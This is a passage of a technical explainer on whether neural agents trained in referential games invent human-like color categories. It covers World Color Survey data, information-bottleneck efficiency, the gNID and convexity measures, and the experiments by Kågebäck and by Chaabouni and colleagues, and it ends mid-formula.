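# Do neural agents invent human-like word categories? Color naming, efficiency and translation

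## Color naming as a test of machine-invented words

In artificial intelligence, emergent communication is the study of the codes that neural networks develop when a task requires one network to pass information to another. Researchers supply no vocabulary. They reward the networks for succeeding at the task over many thousands or millions of rounds, then work out what each signal means. Color has become a common test case because linguists have recorded how people name colors in more than a hundred languages, and researchers can compare an invented vocabulary with those records.

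A network that develops human-like words without a human body or upbringing helps linguists narrow down why human vocabularies look as they do. Messages between machines should also be easier to translate if their codes, optimized for a task, develop human-like categories without being designed to.

A *naming system* is a mapping from the things in a domain to words. In color research, the things are usually small colored chips, each mapped to the word a speaker would use for it. The mapping can be probabilistic, since a speaker might call the same bluish-green chip "green" most of the time and "blue" otherwise.

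### How human languages divide colors

Languages differ in how many color words they have and in which shades each word covers. Italian has *azzurro* and *blu* where English has only *blue*, an example from *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* (2014). *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (2017) gives two more examples. Zuni, spoken in the American Southwest, has no word for orange, and its word for yellow covers those shades. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one word for most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another for parts of green, yellow and orange.

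The anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay doubted that languages divide up color arbitrarily, because common color words translated so easily between places as far apart as Tahiti and Mesoamerica (Hardin, 1998, *Basic Color Terms and Basic Color Categories*). For their book *Basic Color Terms* (1969), they interviewed speakers of 20 languages. They first established each language's basic color terms, the smallest set of simple words with which the speaker could name any color. (*Blonde* does not qualify in English, because it applies to little besides hair and wood.) Then they showed the speaker a board of 329 chips from the Munsell system, which orders colors by hue, lightness and saturation, and asked the speaker to mark all the chips that each word covered and the best example of each word.

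Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic color terms from a stock of eleven categories, which English calls black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. They also concluded that languages acquire these terms in a partly fixed order. A language with two terms has one for black and other dark colors and one for white and other light colors. A third term is for red, and a fourth is for yellow or green. The best examples of each category clustered tightly across languages, but according to Hardin, speakers drew the boundaries between categories inconsistently even within one language.

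Anthropologists immediately criticized the evidence. Kay and Cook (2015) list the complaints in *World Color Survey*: the sample was small, some languages had a single informant, all the informants also spoke English, the interviews took place around San Francisco, and there were too few unwritten languages. The World Color Survey (WCS) was begun in 1976 to answer these complaints. With help from SIL International, an organization of linguist-missionaries, it gathered color names in the field from speakers of 110 unwritten languages in 45 families, with an average of 24 speakers per language. Fieldworkers showed each speaker 330 chips, one at a time and in a fixed scrambled order, and wrote down the name given to each. The chips were 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten neutral chips from black through gray to white. The survey therefore shows how often speakers of each language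 chose each word for each chip, which is a probabilistic naming system.

### CIELAB and the test for shared tendencies

Until 2003 the case for universals rested largely on visual inspection, and people easily see clusters in points that lie at random. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, replaced inspection with a statistical test. They needed a way to say how far apart two colors are, and the Munsell system has no such measure. They therefore converted the chips to CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space in which distance approximates how different two colors look to people. One coordinate, L\*, is lightness. The other two, a\* and b\*, form a plane in which the angle gives the hue and the distance from the center gives the saturation. The distance between two colors is the ordinary straight-line distance:

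√((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²)

Kay and Regier represented each color word by the center of the chips that speakers named with it. They then found the distance from each word to the nearest word in every other language and added up these distances. A small total means that words from different languages cluster together. To see what chance would produce, they rotated each language's centers around the hue circle by a different random angle, and repeated this 1,000 times. Rotation keeps the spacing of words within a language and removes only the agreement between languages. The total for the real languages was lower than all 1,000 rotated totals. The effect is clear but moderate in size. The rotated data were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as the real data, according to Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2015) in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language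 Universals*.

The WCS centers also tend to fall near the centers of the English basic terms. Boundaries vary a good deal, though, and most WCS languages use a single word for green and blue. Kay and Cook add that a few languages violate the general pattern. "Universal" in this literature means a strong statistical tendency, and comparing networks with "human languages" means comparing them with a varied population.

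In the experiments with neural networks, CIELAB's three coordinates also usually serve as the network's input. The coordinates are based on a rough model of human color vision, so some of any later resemblance to human categories may come from the input. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, call CIELAB's psychological validity disputable, and they compared naming systems chip by chip without it.

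Color also lets experimenters watch people remake a naming system in the laboratory. Xu and colleagues taught participants two to six invented color words from a handful of labeled chips. Each participant then labeled all 330 chips, and a sample of these labels became the lesson for the next participant. There were 30 such chains of 13 learners. In the 20 chains that began with random labels, the systems soon became orderly and moved closer to those of the WCS. From the fourth learner onward, their distance from WCS languages did not differ significantly from the distance of WCS languages from one another. Rotating the final systems around the hue circle made the match worse, so orderliness alone does not explain it. However, all the participants spoke English, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate general human biases from the effects of already knowing a language.

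Color offers a combination that few other areas of vocabulary can match: cross-language data, a workable measure of perceived difference and experiments on transmission. But Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, objected that color categories are unrepresentative of categories in general and that language is more than naming. If he is right, results on color may not extend far to other words, and someone who has matched up a language's labels may still not understand much of the language.

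### One round of a referential game

The networks in these studies play a *referential game*, in which a speaker sees a target and sends a message, and a listener must identify or reconstruct the target from it. "Speaker" and "listener" are names for two neural networks, that is, two mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The version used by Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, is simple enough to follow from start to finish:

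1. The program picks one of the 330 WCS chips at random as the target and gives its CIELAB coordinates to the speaker.
2. The speaker computes a probability for each of 1,024 possible words. The words are arbitrary symbols, in effect numbers from 1 to 1,024. There are more of them than chips, so the speaker could in principle have a separate word for every chip.
3. The program draws one word according to those probabilities and passes it to the listener.
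4. The listener also receives two chips, the target and a *distractor*, without any mark to show which is which. It computes a probability that each is the target.
5. The round succeeds if the listener gives the target the higher probability.

At first the weights are random, so the words mean nothing and the listener can only guess. After each batch of rounds, a training algorithm changes the weights a little. For the listener, the algorithm calculates which small changes would have raised the probability of the right chip, given the word, and makes them. The speaker is harder to train because it must choose one of 1,024 separate words, and a word can't be changed slightly. One method, called REINFORCE, works by trial and error. If a word led to a better result than the recent average, the algorithm makes the speaker more likely to use that word for that color. If the result was worse, it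 makes the speaker less likely to use it. Another method, Gumbel-Softmax, lets the speaker send a blend of words during training so that the algorithm can calculate improvements for both networks together. After training, the speaker goes back to sending single words.

Suppose the speaker by chance sends word 417 for a dark blue chip and the listener picks the right chip. Both networks become slightly more likely to repeat the association. Because the same weights process every color, the change also affects similar blues, and word 417 can spread over a region of color space. In the study by Chaabouni and colleagues, this took about six million rounds on average. The result is an *emergent code*, a naming system that agents develop by playing a game, without being given any human words. The agents were rewarded only for success in the game, and nothing in the training specified which colors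 belong together.

Experimenters can vary nearly every part of this set-up. Chaabouni and colleagues control the difficulty by requiring a minimum CIELAB distance between target and distractor. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, by Kågebäck and colleagues (2020), the listener sees no chips and has to reconstruct the color from the word. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the color before the speaker receives it.

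### Earlier simulations

Researchers were simulating agents that name colors long before deep learning. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, wanted to design robots that could agree on color words in unfamiliar surroundings. They compared agents whose categories came from simulated genetic evolution, individual learning or feedback in communication, and they hoped for human-like categories because "this would enable communication with humans". Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, simulated many separate populations, each developing its own words for a one-dimensional range of hues. The agents' one human trait was the smallest difference in hue they could notice, which varied along the spectrum as it does in people. With this trait, the populations reproduced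 the statistical clustering of the World Color Survey (WCS). Baronchelli and colleagues later found that arbitrary substitutes for the trait did not guarantee the match, and that chance events could lead a single population far from the common pattern. A human-like result is more surprising from deep networks than from these models, which researchers built to test particular causes, because deep networks are general-purpose learners that engineers developed for other purposes.

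### Four meanings of "convergence"

A report that networks converge on human-like color naming may be making any of four claims. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

- Efficiency: the code lies near the *efficiency frontier*, the curve that gives the highest accuracy attainable at each level of complexity. Complexity is the amount of information that words carry about the speaker's meanings, and accuracy is the amount that they carry about the actual color.
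- Position: the code lies on the same stretch of the frontier as human languages do.
- Resemblance: the code draws its category boundaries in similar places.
- Translatability: someone could put the code's words into a human language and preserve what they convey.

An efficient code is not necessarily human-like. A code with one word for all colors is efficient by this definition, since it conveys nothing and has no complexity, and so is a code with a separate word for every chip. No known language resembles either. Human languages occupy a short stretch toward the simple end of the frontier. The networks of Chaabouni and colleagues ended up on much the same stretch, which supports the claim that their codes lie where human languages do as well as the claim that they are efficient.

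A code's position, though, consists of only two numbers, which don't determine how it sorts the 330 chips, so two codes can share a position and still divide the hues at different points. When Chaabouni and colleagues compared the divisions directly, they found partial differences alongside common features. One common feature was *convexity*, which means that any color between two members of a category also belongs to that category. Success in the game guarantees even less about how agents divide the colors. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first trained agents on people's use of English color words and then had them play the game. The agents communicated with high accuracy, but many of their categories, including "green", became highly non-convex.

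Translatability is the hardest of the four to establish directly. It does not require identical boundaries, since people translate between English and languages with a single word for green and blue. But a translator who meets that word must use other information to choose between the two English words, or leave the color ambiguous. Even a code that divides color in a way no human language does can sometimes be translated. If a code had one word per color chip, an observer who had seen enough examples could give nearly every word a rough English equivalent such as "blue". In the other direction, "blue" would correspond to dozens of words, and the translator would have no basis for choosing among them. How well a code translates therefore depends on the direction of translation, how much detail must survive, and what the translator knows about how the words are used, none of which can be determined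 from the code's position on the efficiency curve.

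## How efficiency and resemblance are measured

Scoring a naming system for efficiency requires a model of what speakers try to convey and how much of it reaches the listener. Chaabouni and colleagues took their model from research on human languages. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) treated color naming as compression and applied the *information bottleneck* (IB), a principle for compressing one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. The speaker compresses a mental representation of a color into a word, which should preserve as much as possible about the color.

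### From a color chip to the listener's reconstruction

The model has four steps:

1. A color chip comes up for discussion. The *need distribution* gives the probability of each chip, that is, how often people have to talk about that color.
2. The speaker forms a meaning, m. Because people perceive and remember colors imprecisely, the meaning is a spread of probability over many colors. It has the shape of a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on the chip in CIELAB. A color u at distance d from the chip gets a probability proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). Zaslavsky and colleagues set σ² to 64, which makes σ 8 CIELAB units, a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. A color 8 units from the chip gets about 61% as much probability as the chip itself, and a color 24 units away gets about 1%.
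3. The speaker chooses a word, w, with probability q(w|m). These probabilities make up the naming system, and for a human language the survey supplies them.
4. The listener receives the word without error and reconstructs a meaning. Many meanings could have led to that word, so the listener averages them, giving more weight to the likelier ones: m̂(u) = Σ q(m|w) m(u).

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that this ideal listener loses as little information as possible when interpreting the words, so any inefficiency comes from the naming system. Their naming probabilities average over all the speakers of a language and so combine disagreement between people with any hesitation within one person.

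For neural networks, the Gaussian meanings are a scoring assumption. The networks of Chaabouni and colleagues received exact coordinates and never used these meanings in the game, so their scores describe how well the invented words would serve a speaker with human-like uncertainty about color. The agents in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* are closer to the model because that experiment used the model's noise and need distribution as well as its coordinates.

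### Complexity and accuracy in bits

The unit for both quantities is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Complexity is the mutual information between meanings and words:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

Here p(m) is the probability of a meaning and q(w) is how often the speaker uses the word overall. Complexity is zero if the speaker's choice of word doesn't depend on the meaning, and it grows as the choice depends more closely on the meaning. A rare word adds little to complexity, so complexity is not the same as the number of words.

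Accuracy, I(W;U), is the mutual information between words and the actual color, U. It is directly related to how well the listener reconstructs the speaker's meaning. The standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D[m‖m̂] = Σ m(u) log₂ [m(u) / m̂(u)]

The mismatch is zero when the reconstruction is perfect. Zaslavsky and colleagues show that its average over all conversations equals I(M;U) − I(W;U), where I(W;U) is the accuracy. I(M;U) is the information that the speaker's own meaning holds about the color, and it does not depend on the choice of words. Raising accuracy by one bit therefore lowers the average mismatch by one bit.

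For example, suppose there are only four hues, all equally frequent, arranged on a ring in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Each meaning assigns a probability of 1/2 to its own hue, 1/4 to each of the two neighboring hues and 0 to the opposite hue.

With one word for everything, the listener learns nothing, so complexity and accuracy are both 0. With a different word for each of the four meanings, the word identifies the meaning exactly, so complexity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Accuracy is only 0.5 bits, because hearing a word reduces the listener's uncertainty about the hue from 2 bits to 1.5. Before hearing a word, the listener considers all four hues equally likely. After hearing the word for red, the listener still assigns a probability of 1/2 to red and 1/4 to each of its two neighbors.

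If the speaker has two words, one for red and yellow and one for green and blue, complexity is 1 bit. A listener who hears the red-yellow word averages the meanings for red and yellow and gets 3/8 for red, 3/8 for yellow and 1/8 for each of the other hues. The remaining uncertainty is about 1.81 bits, so accuracy is about 0.19. If the two words instead cover opposite hues, red with green and yellow with blue, complexity is still 1 bit. But accuracy is 0, because the average of two opposite meanings is 1/4 for every hue, which is what the listener already believed.

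| Naming system for the ring | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, opposite pairs | 1 | 0 |
| Two words, adjacent pairs | 1 | 0.19 |
| One vague word or four exact words, by coin toss | 1 | 0.25 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.5 |

The coin-toss system shows that the adjacent split is not optimal. Its speaker has five words, a vague one for all hues and an exact one for each, and uses the vague word half the time and the exact one the other half. Complexity and accuracy are then halfway between those of the one-word and four-word systems, so at 1 bit of complexity, accuracy is 0.25 bits, compared with 0.19 for the adjacent split. A search for the best systems must therefore include probabilistic systems as well as neat partitions.

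### The role of β and the computation of the frontier

An efficient system minimizes

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The number β sets the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, with one bit of accuracy offsetting β bits of complexity. Words carry information about the color only through the speaker's meaning, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. If β is 1 or less, the accuracy gained from extra words can't outweigh the added complexity, and a single word for everything is as good as any system. As β grows without limit, the best system gives every color its own word. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) state both limits in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. On the ring, four words are better than one only when β is above 4.

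Each value of β between these extremes has a best system, and together these systems form the efficiency frontier. The slope of the frontier at each point is 1/β. Where β is close to 1, another bit of complexity adds nearly one bit of accuracy, and the gain shrinks as β increases.

The best systems have a recognizable form:

q(w|m) ∝ q(w) exp(−β D[m‖m̂_w])

The speaker favors words that are common overall and words whose reconstruction fits the meaning well. As β increases, fit matters more. Unless β is infinite, a word's probability declines gradually as the fit gets worse, so efficient categories have gradual boundaries.

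The formula can't be solved in one step, because the listener's reconstructions depend on the speaker's probabilities and vice versa. A program therefore starts with a guess for one, computes the other from it, and alternates until neither changes. This can end in a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. To reduce the risk, Zaslavsky and colleagues began with a very high β and 330 words, one per chip. They lowered β through 1,500 values, starting each search from the previous solution. As β falls, words merge until one is left. The resulting curve is an estimate of the frontier, because some searches may still have missed the best solution.

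### Reading off inefficiency

To score a language, Zaslavsky and colleagues first find the β at which it comes closest to the optimum. They then compare the language with the best system at that β:

ε = (complexity of the language − complexity of the optimum) / β + (accuracy of the optimum − accuracy of the language)

If the language and the optimal system are equally complex, ε is how much less accurate the language is, in bits. On a graph with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, ε is the vertical distance between the language and the line tangent to the frontier at the optimum.

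Chaabouni and colleagues define inefficiency differently, as the shortest straight-line distance from a system to the curve in any direction, so their score is not comparable with ε. For example, a language 0.18 bits directly below a nearly straight stretch of the frontier with a slope close to 1 has an ε of 0.18, but its shortest distance to the frontier, measured diagonally, is only about 0.13. The published figures also rest on different need distributions. Chaabouni and colleagues assumed that every color is equally frequent, whereas the main 2018 results do not, and changing the need distribution moves both the frontier and the languages. Agents and humans can safely be compared within one paper if both are treated the same way, as they were when Chaabouni and colleagues found that their agents' inefficiency fell within the human range.

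Even ε depends on the assumptions used to compute it. Zaslavsky and colleagues rescored the human languages with other values of σ², the speaker's uncertainty about color. Average ε was 0.13 at σ² = 36, 0.18 at 64 and 0.26 at 500. A reported ε is therefore hard to interpret without its σ² and need distribution.

### gNID, a measure of resemblance

Resemblance needs a score of its own. The usual one is *generalized normalized information distance*, or gNID, which Zaslavsky and colleagues introduced in the same study. Imagine that one speaker of each system names the same color without hearing the other. If the systems divide colors alike, someone who hears one word can predict a lot about the other. The score is

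gNID(W₁, W₂) = 1 − I(W₁;W₂) / max{I(W₁;W₁′), I(W₂;W₂′)}

I(W₁;W₂) is the information that the two speakers' words share. I(W₁;W₁′) is the information shared by the words of two speakers of system 1 who name the same color independently, and I(W₂;W₂′) is the same for system 2. The score is 0 for identical systems and 1 for systems whose words share no information.

The denominator accounts for disagreement among speakers of the same language. An older measure, NID, is meant for systems with exactly one word per color and divides by the variety of words in each system instead. In probabilistic systems, where speakers may use different words for the same color, NID can give a language a positive distance from itself. When each color has exactly one word, gNID and NID are equal. On the ring, the adjacent split and the opposite split are at distance 1, because knowing that a hue is red or yellow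 doesn't help predict whether it is in the group with red and green. The adjacent split and the four-word system are at distance 0.5.

gNID suits invented codes because it ignores labels. Word 417 can match "blue" without anyone having paired them beforehand. It also has blind spots. It doesn't use the distances between colors, so it can't tell a disagreement about two neighboring blues from one about blue and yellow. Colors that people rarely need count for little. And a single number doesn't reveal which boundary is out of place, which a translator would want to know.

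The formula also has no threshold for "human-like". In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) set one at 0.29, the lowest score among three pairs they had selected as dissimilar, each pairing a human language with an artificial system. This is a reasonable working rule, but other examples would have given a different number. The choice of comparison matters too, because researchers often report a code's distance from the nearest of the 110 WCS languages, and having that many candidates makes a close match more likely.

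### The rotation test

A language's closeness to the frontier would mean little if every tidy division of color space could come as close. To test this, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting its whole naming system along the 40 hue columns of the WCS board, then scored each variant for efficiency. Kay and Regier used rotations to measure agreement between languages, whereas this test compares each language only with shifted copies of itself.

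In 93% of the languages, the real system was more efficient than all 39 of its rotated variants. In the other 7%, it was more efficient than most of them, and the most efficient variant was only a small rotation away. The figure rose from 93% to 98% when all colors were treated as equally frequent. Zaslavsky and colleagues had estimated the original need distribution from the real, unrotated languages, which might have favored the real systems.

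A shifted system has the same number of categories in the same arrangement on the board, so the real languages' advantage must come from where their categories lie. Zaslavsky and colleagues trace this advantage to the irregular shape the color chips form in CIELAB, where some hues extend further out than others. If the chips formed a perfectly even ring, a shift would make no difference. The result therefore depends on how well CIELAB represents color perception, although the researchers obtained similar results with another perceptual space, CIELUV.

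The test also compares a language only with its own rotations, so a language can score better than all of them and still score worse than a system with a different layout. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore also compared human languages with 1,800 artificial systems of 3 to 20 categories, in which each category was a randomly stretched bell curve centered on a randomly chosen chip. These systems had an average ε of 0.33, well above the 0.18 of human languages. But the result depends on how the random systems are generated. Carlsson and colleagues used a simpler method and found that their random systems tended to be more efficient than human ones.

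### The convexity score

Real categories are often nearly, but not fully, convex, and a yes-or-no test would give a category with one stray chip the same result as a completely disordered one. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, therefore recommend measuring properties such as convexity in degrees, usually from 0 to 1. With a graded score, researchers can measure how far an apparent exception departs from a universal and test whether systems that are easier to learn or more efficient have more of the property.

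For color, Carlsson and colleagues used a formula that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik had published earlier. The *convex hull* of a category is the smallest convex region of CIELAB that contains all its chips, like a sheet stretched tightly around them. The convexity of a category named by word w is

dcc(w) = number of chips in the category / number of chips in its convex hull

If a word covers 40 chips and their hull contains 50, the score is 0.8. The score of a whole system, dc(S), is the average over its categories, weighted by size:

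dc(S) = Σ |w| · dcc(w) / Σ |w|

Here |w| is the number of chips in the category. If the system's only other word covers 10 chips and fills its hull completely, the system scores (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 0.84. Each chip must belong to exactly one category, so for a probabilistic system researchers first assign each chip to its most common name. This discards the soft category boundaries that gNID takes into account.

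A low convexity score is good evidence that a code's categories are scattered, but a high score is much weaker evidence that they are human-like. A code scores a perfect 1 if it uses one word for all the chips or a separate word for each. Carlsson and colleagues tested less extreme cases by cutting the chart into vertical strips by hue alone, so that each word covered everything from the palest to the darkest shade. These systems were slightly more convex than those of the WCS, perhaps because the human data contain noise, but they were not especially efficient and did not resemble human systems.

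### How human languages score

Zaslavsky and colleagues analyzed the 110 WCS languages and American English. They left 15 WCS languages out of the average scores because some chips had too few responses. Since nobody knows how often speakers of these languages mention each color, they estimated a single need distribution from the naming data. For each language, they found the distribution that would make its words as informative as possible about the chips, and then averaged the results. This risks circularity, because they used the same data to estimate part of the model and to test it. To guard against this, they estimated the distribution from four-fifths of the languages and scored the remaining fifth, repeating the process for each fifth.

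They repeated the analysis once with all colors equally frequent and once with frequencies based on how often colors appear in objects in photographs. In the table, gNID is the distance between each language and the optimal system at that language's β.

| Assumed need distribution | ε | gNID | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from color naming | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| All colors equal | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.06 |
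| Estimated from photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

The finding of efficiency is fairly robust, since the languages stay near the frontier under all three assumptions. The finding of resemblance is more fragile, because the distance between real and optimal languages more than doubles without the need distribution taken from naming data. Testing on held-out languages shows that the model didn't merely memorize particular languages, but it doesn't establish that the estimated frequencies match how often people talk about each color.

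The values of β are all only slightly above 1, so human languages lie on the steep part of the frontier, where extra complexity adds the most accuracy. According to Carlsson and colleagues, the complexity of the WCS systems runs from 0.84 to 2.65 bits. Giving each of the 330 chips its own word would take about 8.4 bits if all the chips were equally frequent. Small changes in β along this stretch produce very different vocabularies. Bété, a language of Ivory Coast with three main color terms, has a β of 1.021, and English, with eleven, has 1.085.

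Zaslavsky and colleagues also scored the languages on an earlier efficiency measure by Regier, Kemp and Kay, in which complexity depends only on the number of main color terms. Compared with the optimal systems under that measure, the languages had an average ε of 0.70 and an average gNID of 0.47. The two approaches did about equally well on maps that show only the most common name for each chip (NID of 0.32 for the earlier measure and 0.31 for IB). They differ at the boundaries between color categories, which are soft in real languages. The earlier measure gives no advantage to probabilistic naming, so its optimal systems have hard boundaries.

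Soft edges also allow new categories to emerge gradually. As β rises, the optimal systems gain categories at critical values, in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay proposed. Near such a value, a new category exists but there is little agreement on it. Agarabi, spoken in Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, spoken in Ivory Coast, each have six main color categories. Blue is well established in Dyimini, but Agarabi speakers agree on it less. Dyimini therefore has higher complexity under the theory (and a β of 1.038 against 1.033), although the two languages would be equal by word count.

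The fit is worst for the simplest languages. As β rises from 1, the optimal systems first acquire a yellow category, then black, white and red. The simplest WCS languages have categories for black, white and red but no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues connect the early yellow to the shape the chips form in CIELAB, where yellow sticks out. The early yellow appears even when all colors are equally frequent.

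Efficiency scores alone would not show this mismatch. Ejagam, a three-term language of Nigeria and Cameroon, has an ε of 0.06, far better than average, but its gNID from the corresponding optimum is 0.31. Bété has an ε of 0.12 and the same gNID. Both distances exceed the dissimilarity threshold of 0.29 that Carlsson and colleagues later used. English is less efficient, with an ε of 0.42, but closer to its corresponding optimum, with a gNID of 0.18.

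According to Carlsson and colleagues, optimal and human systems diverge only when there are three terms. The 2018 scores for individual languages suggest that some systems with four or five terms diverge too. Chácobo, a Bolivian language with four main terms, has an ε of 0.10 and a gNID of 0.41, and Iwam, a language of Papua New Guinea with five, has 0.20 and 0.41. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the simplest languages may have reached solutions that are reasonably efficient but not the best. That is plausible, since all of them lie close to the curve, but if so, efficiency alone doesn't determine which colors those languages group together.

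## What agents invent when only success is rewarded

In two experiments on color, researchers rewarded networks for communicating well and did not penalize large or complicated vocabularies. The networks used far fewer words than they had available, and their small vocabularies scored about as well for efficiency as human languages do. The agreement between the experiments is more convincing because they defined success, trained the networks and measured efficiency differently. But both rely on CIELAB at several points, which could account for part of the result.

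### Partial credit for a close guess

In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck and colleagues gave their agents credit for near misses. The speaker receives the coordinates of a target chip and has up to 50 words for it. The listener receives only the message and guesses one of the 330 chips. If the guess lies at CIELAB distance d from the target, the reward is

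r = exp(−0.001 d²)

An exact guess earns a reward of 1. A guess 8 units away, a difference people can easily see, still earns 0.94. At 26 units the reward is about 0.5, and at 50 units it is 0.08. Beyond that, the reward is so close to 0 that one bad guess is hardly better than another.

Both networks are small, with a single layer of 20 units between input and output. They learn by REINFORCE, the trial-and-error method, which in most runs worked on the listener's guess. The listener computes a probability for every chip, and the program draws a guess according to those probabilities. Training then reduces

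J = −(1/N) Σ log p(guess | target) · r

where the sum runs over a batch of N games. Reducing J makes guesses more probable in proportion to the reward they earned.

Kågebäck and colleagues also added noise to the color's coordinates before the speaker received them and to the message on its way to the listener. They added the color noise because real objects vary in color. A tree's color changes a lot over time, so a very exact color word would be of little use for referring to it. They trained 25 pairs of agents at each of ten levels of color noise, with variances from 1 to 512, and compared the resulting codes, which had 3 to 11 words.

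More color noise generally led to fewer words, although a low level consistently enlarged the vocabulary. At a variance of 512, the noise typically shifts each coordinate by about 23 units. The chips vary by about that much in lightness, so the speaker could barely tell light colors from dark ones. Noise in the message also reduced the number of words, mostly at the first small amounts. Apart from changing the number of words, color noise had little effect on how the agents divided the colors. For most vocabulary sizes, codes from different noise levels were about as similar as codes from the same level.

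Kågebäck and colleagues compared the efficiency of the codes with that of human languages that have the same number of color terms. They did not compare either with the information bottleneck (IB) frontier. They measured the listener's surprise on learning which chip the speaker meant, −log₂ p(c|w), averaged over all the chips; lower surprise means a more efficient code. If a word covers 32 equally likely chips, the surprise is 5 bits. The average surprise for the agents' codes closely followed that for the World Color Survey (WCS) languages and was clearly lower than that for random divisions of the chart. The agents also came close to the best possible score for *well-formedness*, which is higher when a code groups similar colors together and separates dissimilar ones.

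This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The reward formula also measures color similarity in both the cost and the well-formedness score, so training pushed the agents fairly directly toward good results. A second version of the cost avoids this overlap by using only the agents' naming probabilities, and its results were also in line with earlier findings on people. Random divisions are also easy to beat. A reviewer suggested a harder comparison, with rotated human systems, which the researchers left for future work.

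The experiment shows that agents can match the communication costs of human languages without being told how many words to use. But the agents' category systems resembled human ones less than human ones resembled one another. Carlsson and colleagues later reran the game as a control and found that communication alone led to efficient, human-like systems less clearly than communication combined with new learners.

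### Telling two colors apart

Chaabouni and colleagues' game gives no partial credit, and distance matters only in the choice of distractor. The researchers ranked the distances between all pairs of the 330 chips and set the minimum distance between target and distractor at a percentile of that ranking. At the 50th percentile, every distractor is at least the median distance from the target. At the 20th, some distractors are much closer, so the agents have to make finer distinctions. The researchers tried seven settings from the 20th percentile to the 80th. Below the 20th, the agents failed to learn the game, and above the 80th, the program could not find a distant enough distractor for every target.

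The researchers did 20 runs from random starts at each setting, 140 in total. They analyzed only the 60 runs in which the agents won at least 95% of rounds. To see how the speaker used its words, they drew 25 words from it for each chip, much as a fieldworker might ask 25 people to name it.

All 60 codes were close to the frontier, and their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost exactly as in the WCS languages. A code with about seven equally common words and sharp boundaries would have a complexity of 2.8 bits. Finer distinctions raised complexity gradually. The trend across the seven settings was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but no two settings differed significantly. The setting made no difference to efficiency, and the main results held when the researchers made some colors come up more often than others.

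The 95% requirement may explain why no code was even simpler, since agents with too few words would lose too many rounds. But it does not explain why none of the 60 codes had exactly two words. When Chaabouni and colleagues changed the game so that two words were enough to win every round, the agents still used at least three. No WCS language has a two-word system either, and such systems are extremely rare among human languages. The researchers say they have no explanation, and the lack of two-word systems in the game and in the WCS could have different causes.

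### Stopping short of perfect success

Perhaps the agents' codes are simple because the game requires nothing more. To check this, Chaabouni and colleagues built codes with a clustering program, *fuzzy c-means*, which sorts the chips into a chosen number of groups and lets a chip belong partly to more than one. They treated each group as a word and paired a speaker using these words with a listener that draws the best possible inference from each word. With enough groups, the pair won every round. The table compares the simplest perfect clustering code at each setting with the most successful network code.

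| Minimum distance (percentile) | Success of best network code | Complexity of best network code (bits) | Complexity of perfect clustering code (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.45% | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| 30 | 96.97% | 2.28 | 4.34 |
| 40 | 95.76% | 2.23 | 4.01 |
| 50 | 98.79% | 2.68 | 3.75 |
| 60 | 96.97% | 2.17 | 3.44 |
| 70 | 97.56% | 2.30 | 3.39 |
| 80 | 98.78% | 2.24 | 3.12 |

At the 20th percentile, the clustering code is as complex as a code of about 42 equally common words with sharp boundaries, while the network code is as complex as one of about six. The speaker had 1,024 words available, so the size of its vocabulary was not the limit. The agents used a code less than half as complex as the perfect one and lost nearly 5% of rounds.

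Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the low complexity cannot come from a lack of pressure to communicate. The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because it shows that more complex codes would have won more rounds but not how strongly training pushed the agents toward them. Once a pair of agents wins 95% of its rounds, few rounds are left that would push it to split a category further, and removing the last errors may take many extra words. A comparison with clustering codes that also win 95% of rounds would better test whether weak pressure explains the low complexity. The clustering program also does not search for the least complex perfect code, so a simpler one may exist. Even so, the agents stopped well short of codes that would have earned them more reward, and Chaabouni and colleagues went on to look for the cause.

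### Making messages gradually continuous

They considered two possible bottlenecks. One is the channel, because the speaker must send one word and cannot send a blend of two. The other is the networks' capacity, which might be too small for a more complex code.

To test the channel, the researchers kept the minimum distance at the 50th percentile and varied how discrete the messages were during training. REINFORCE uses single words throughout, whereas the blend in Gumbel-Softmax is a list of 1,024 weights that add up to 1. The weight of word i is

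yᵢ = exp[(log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ]

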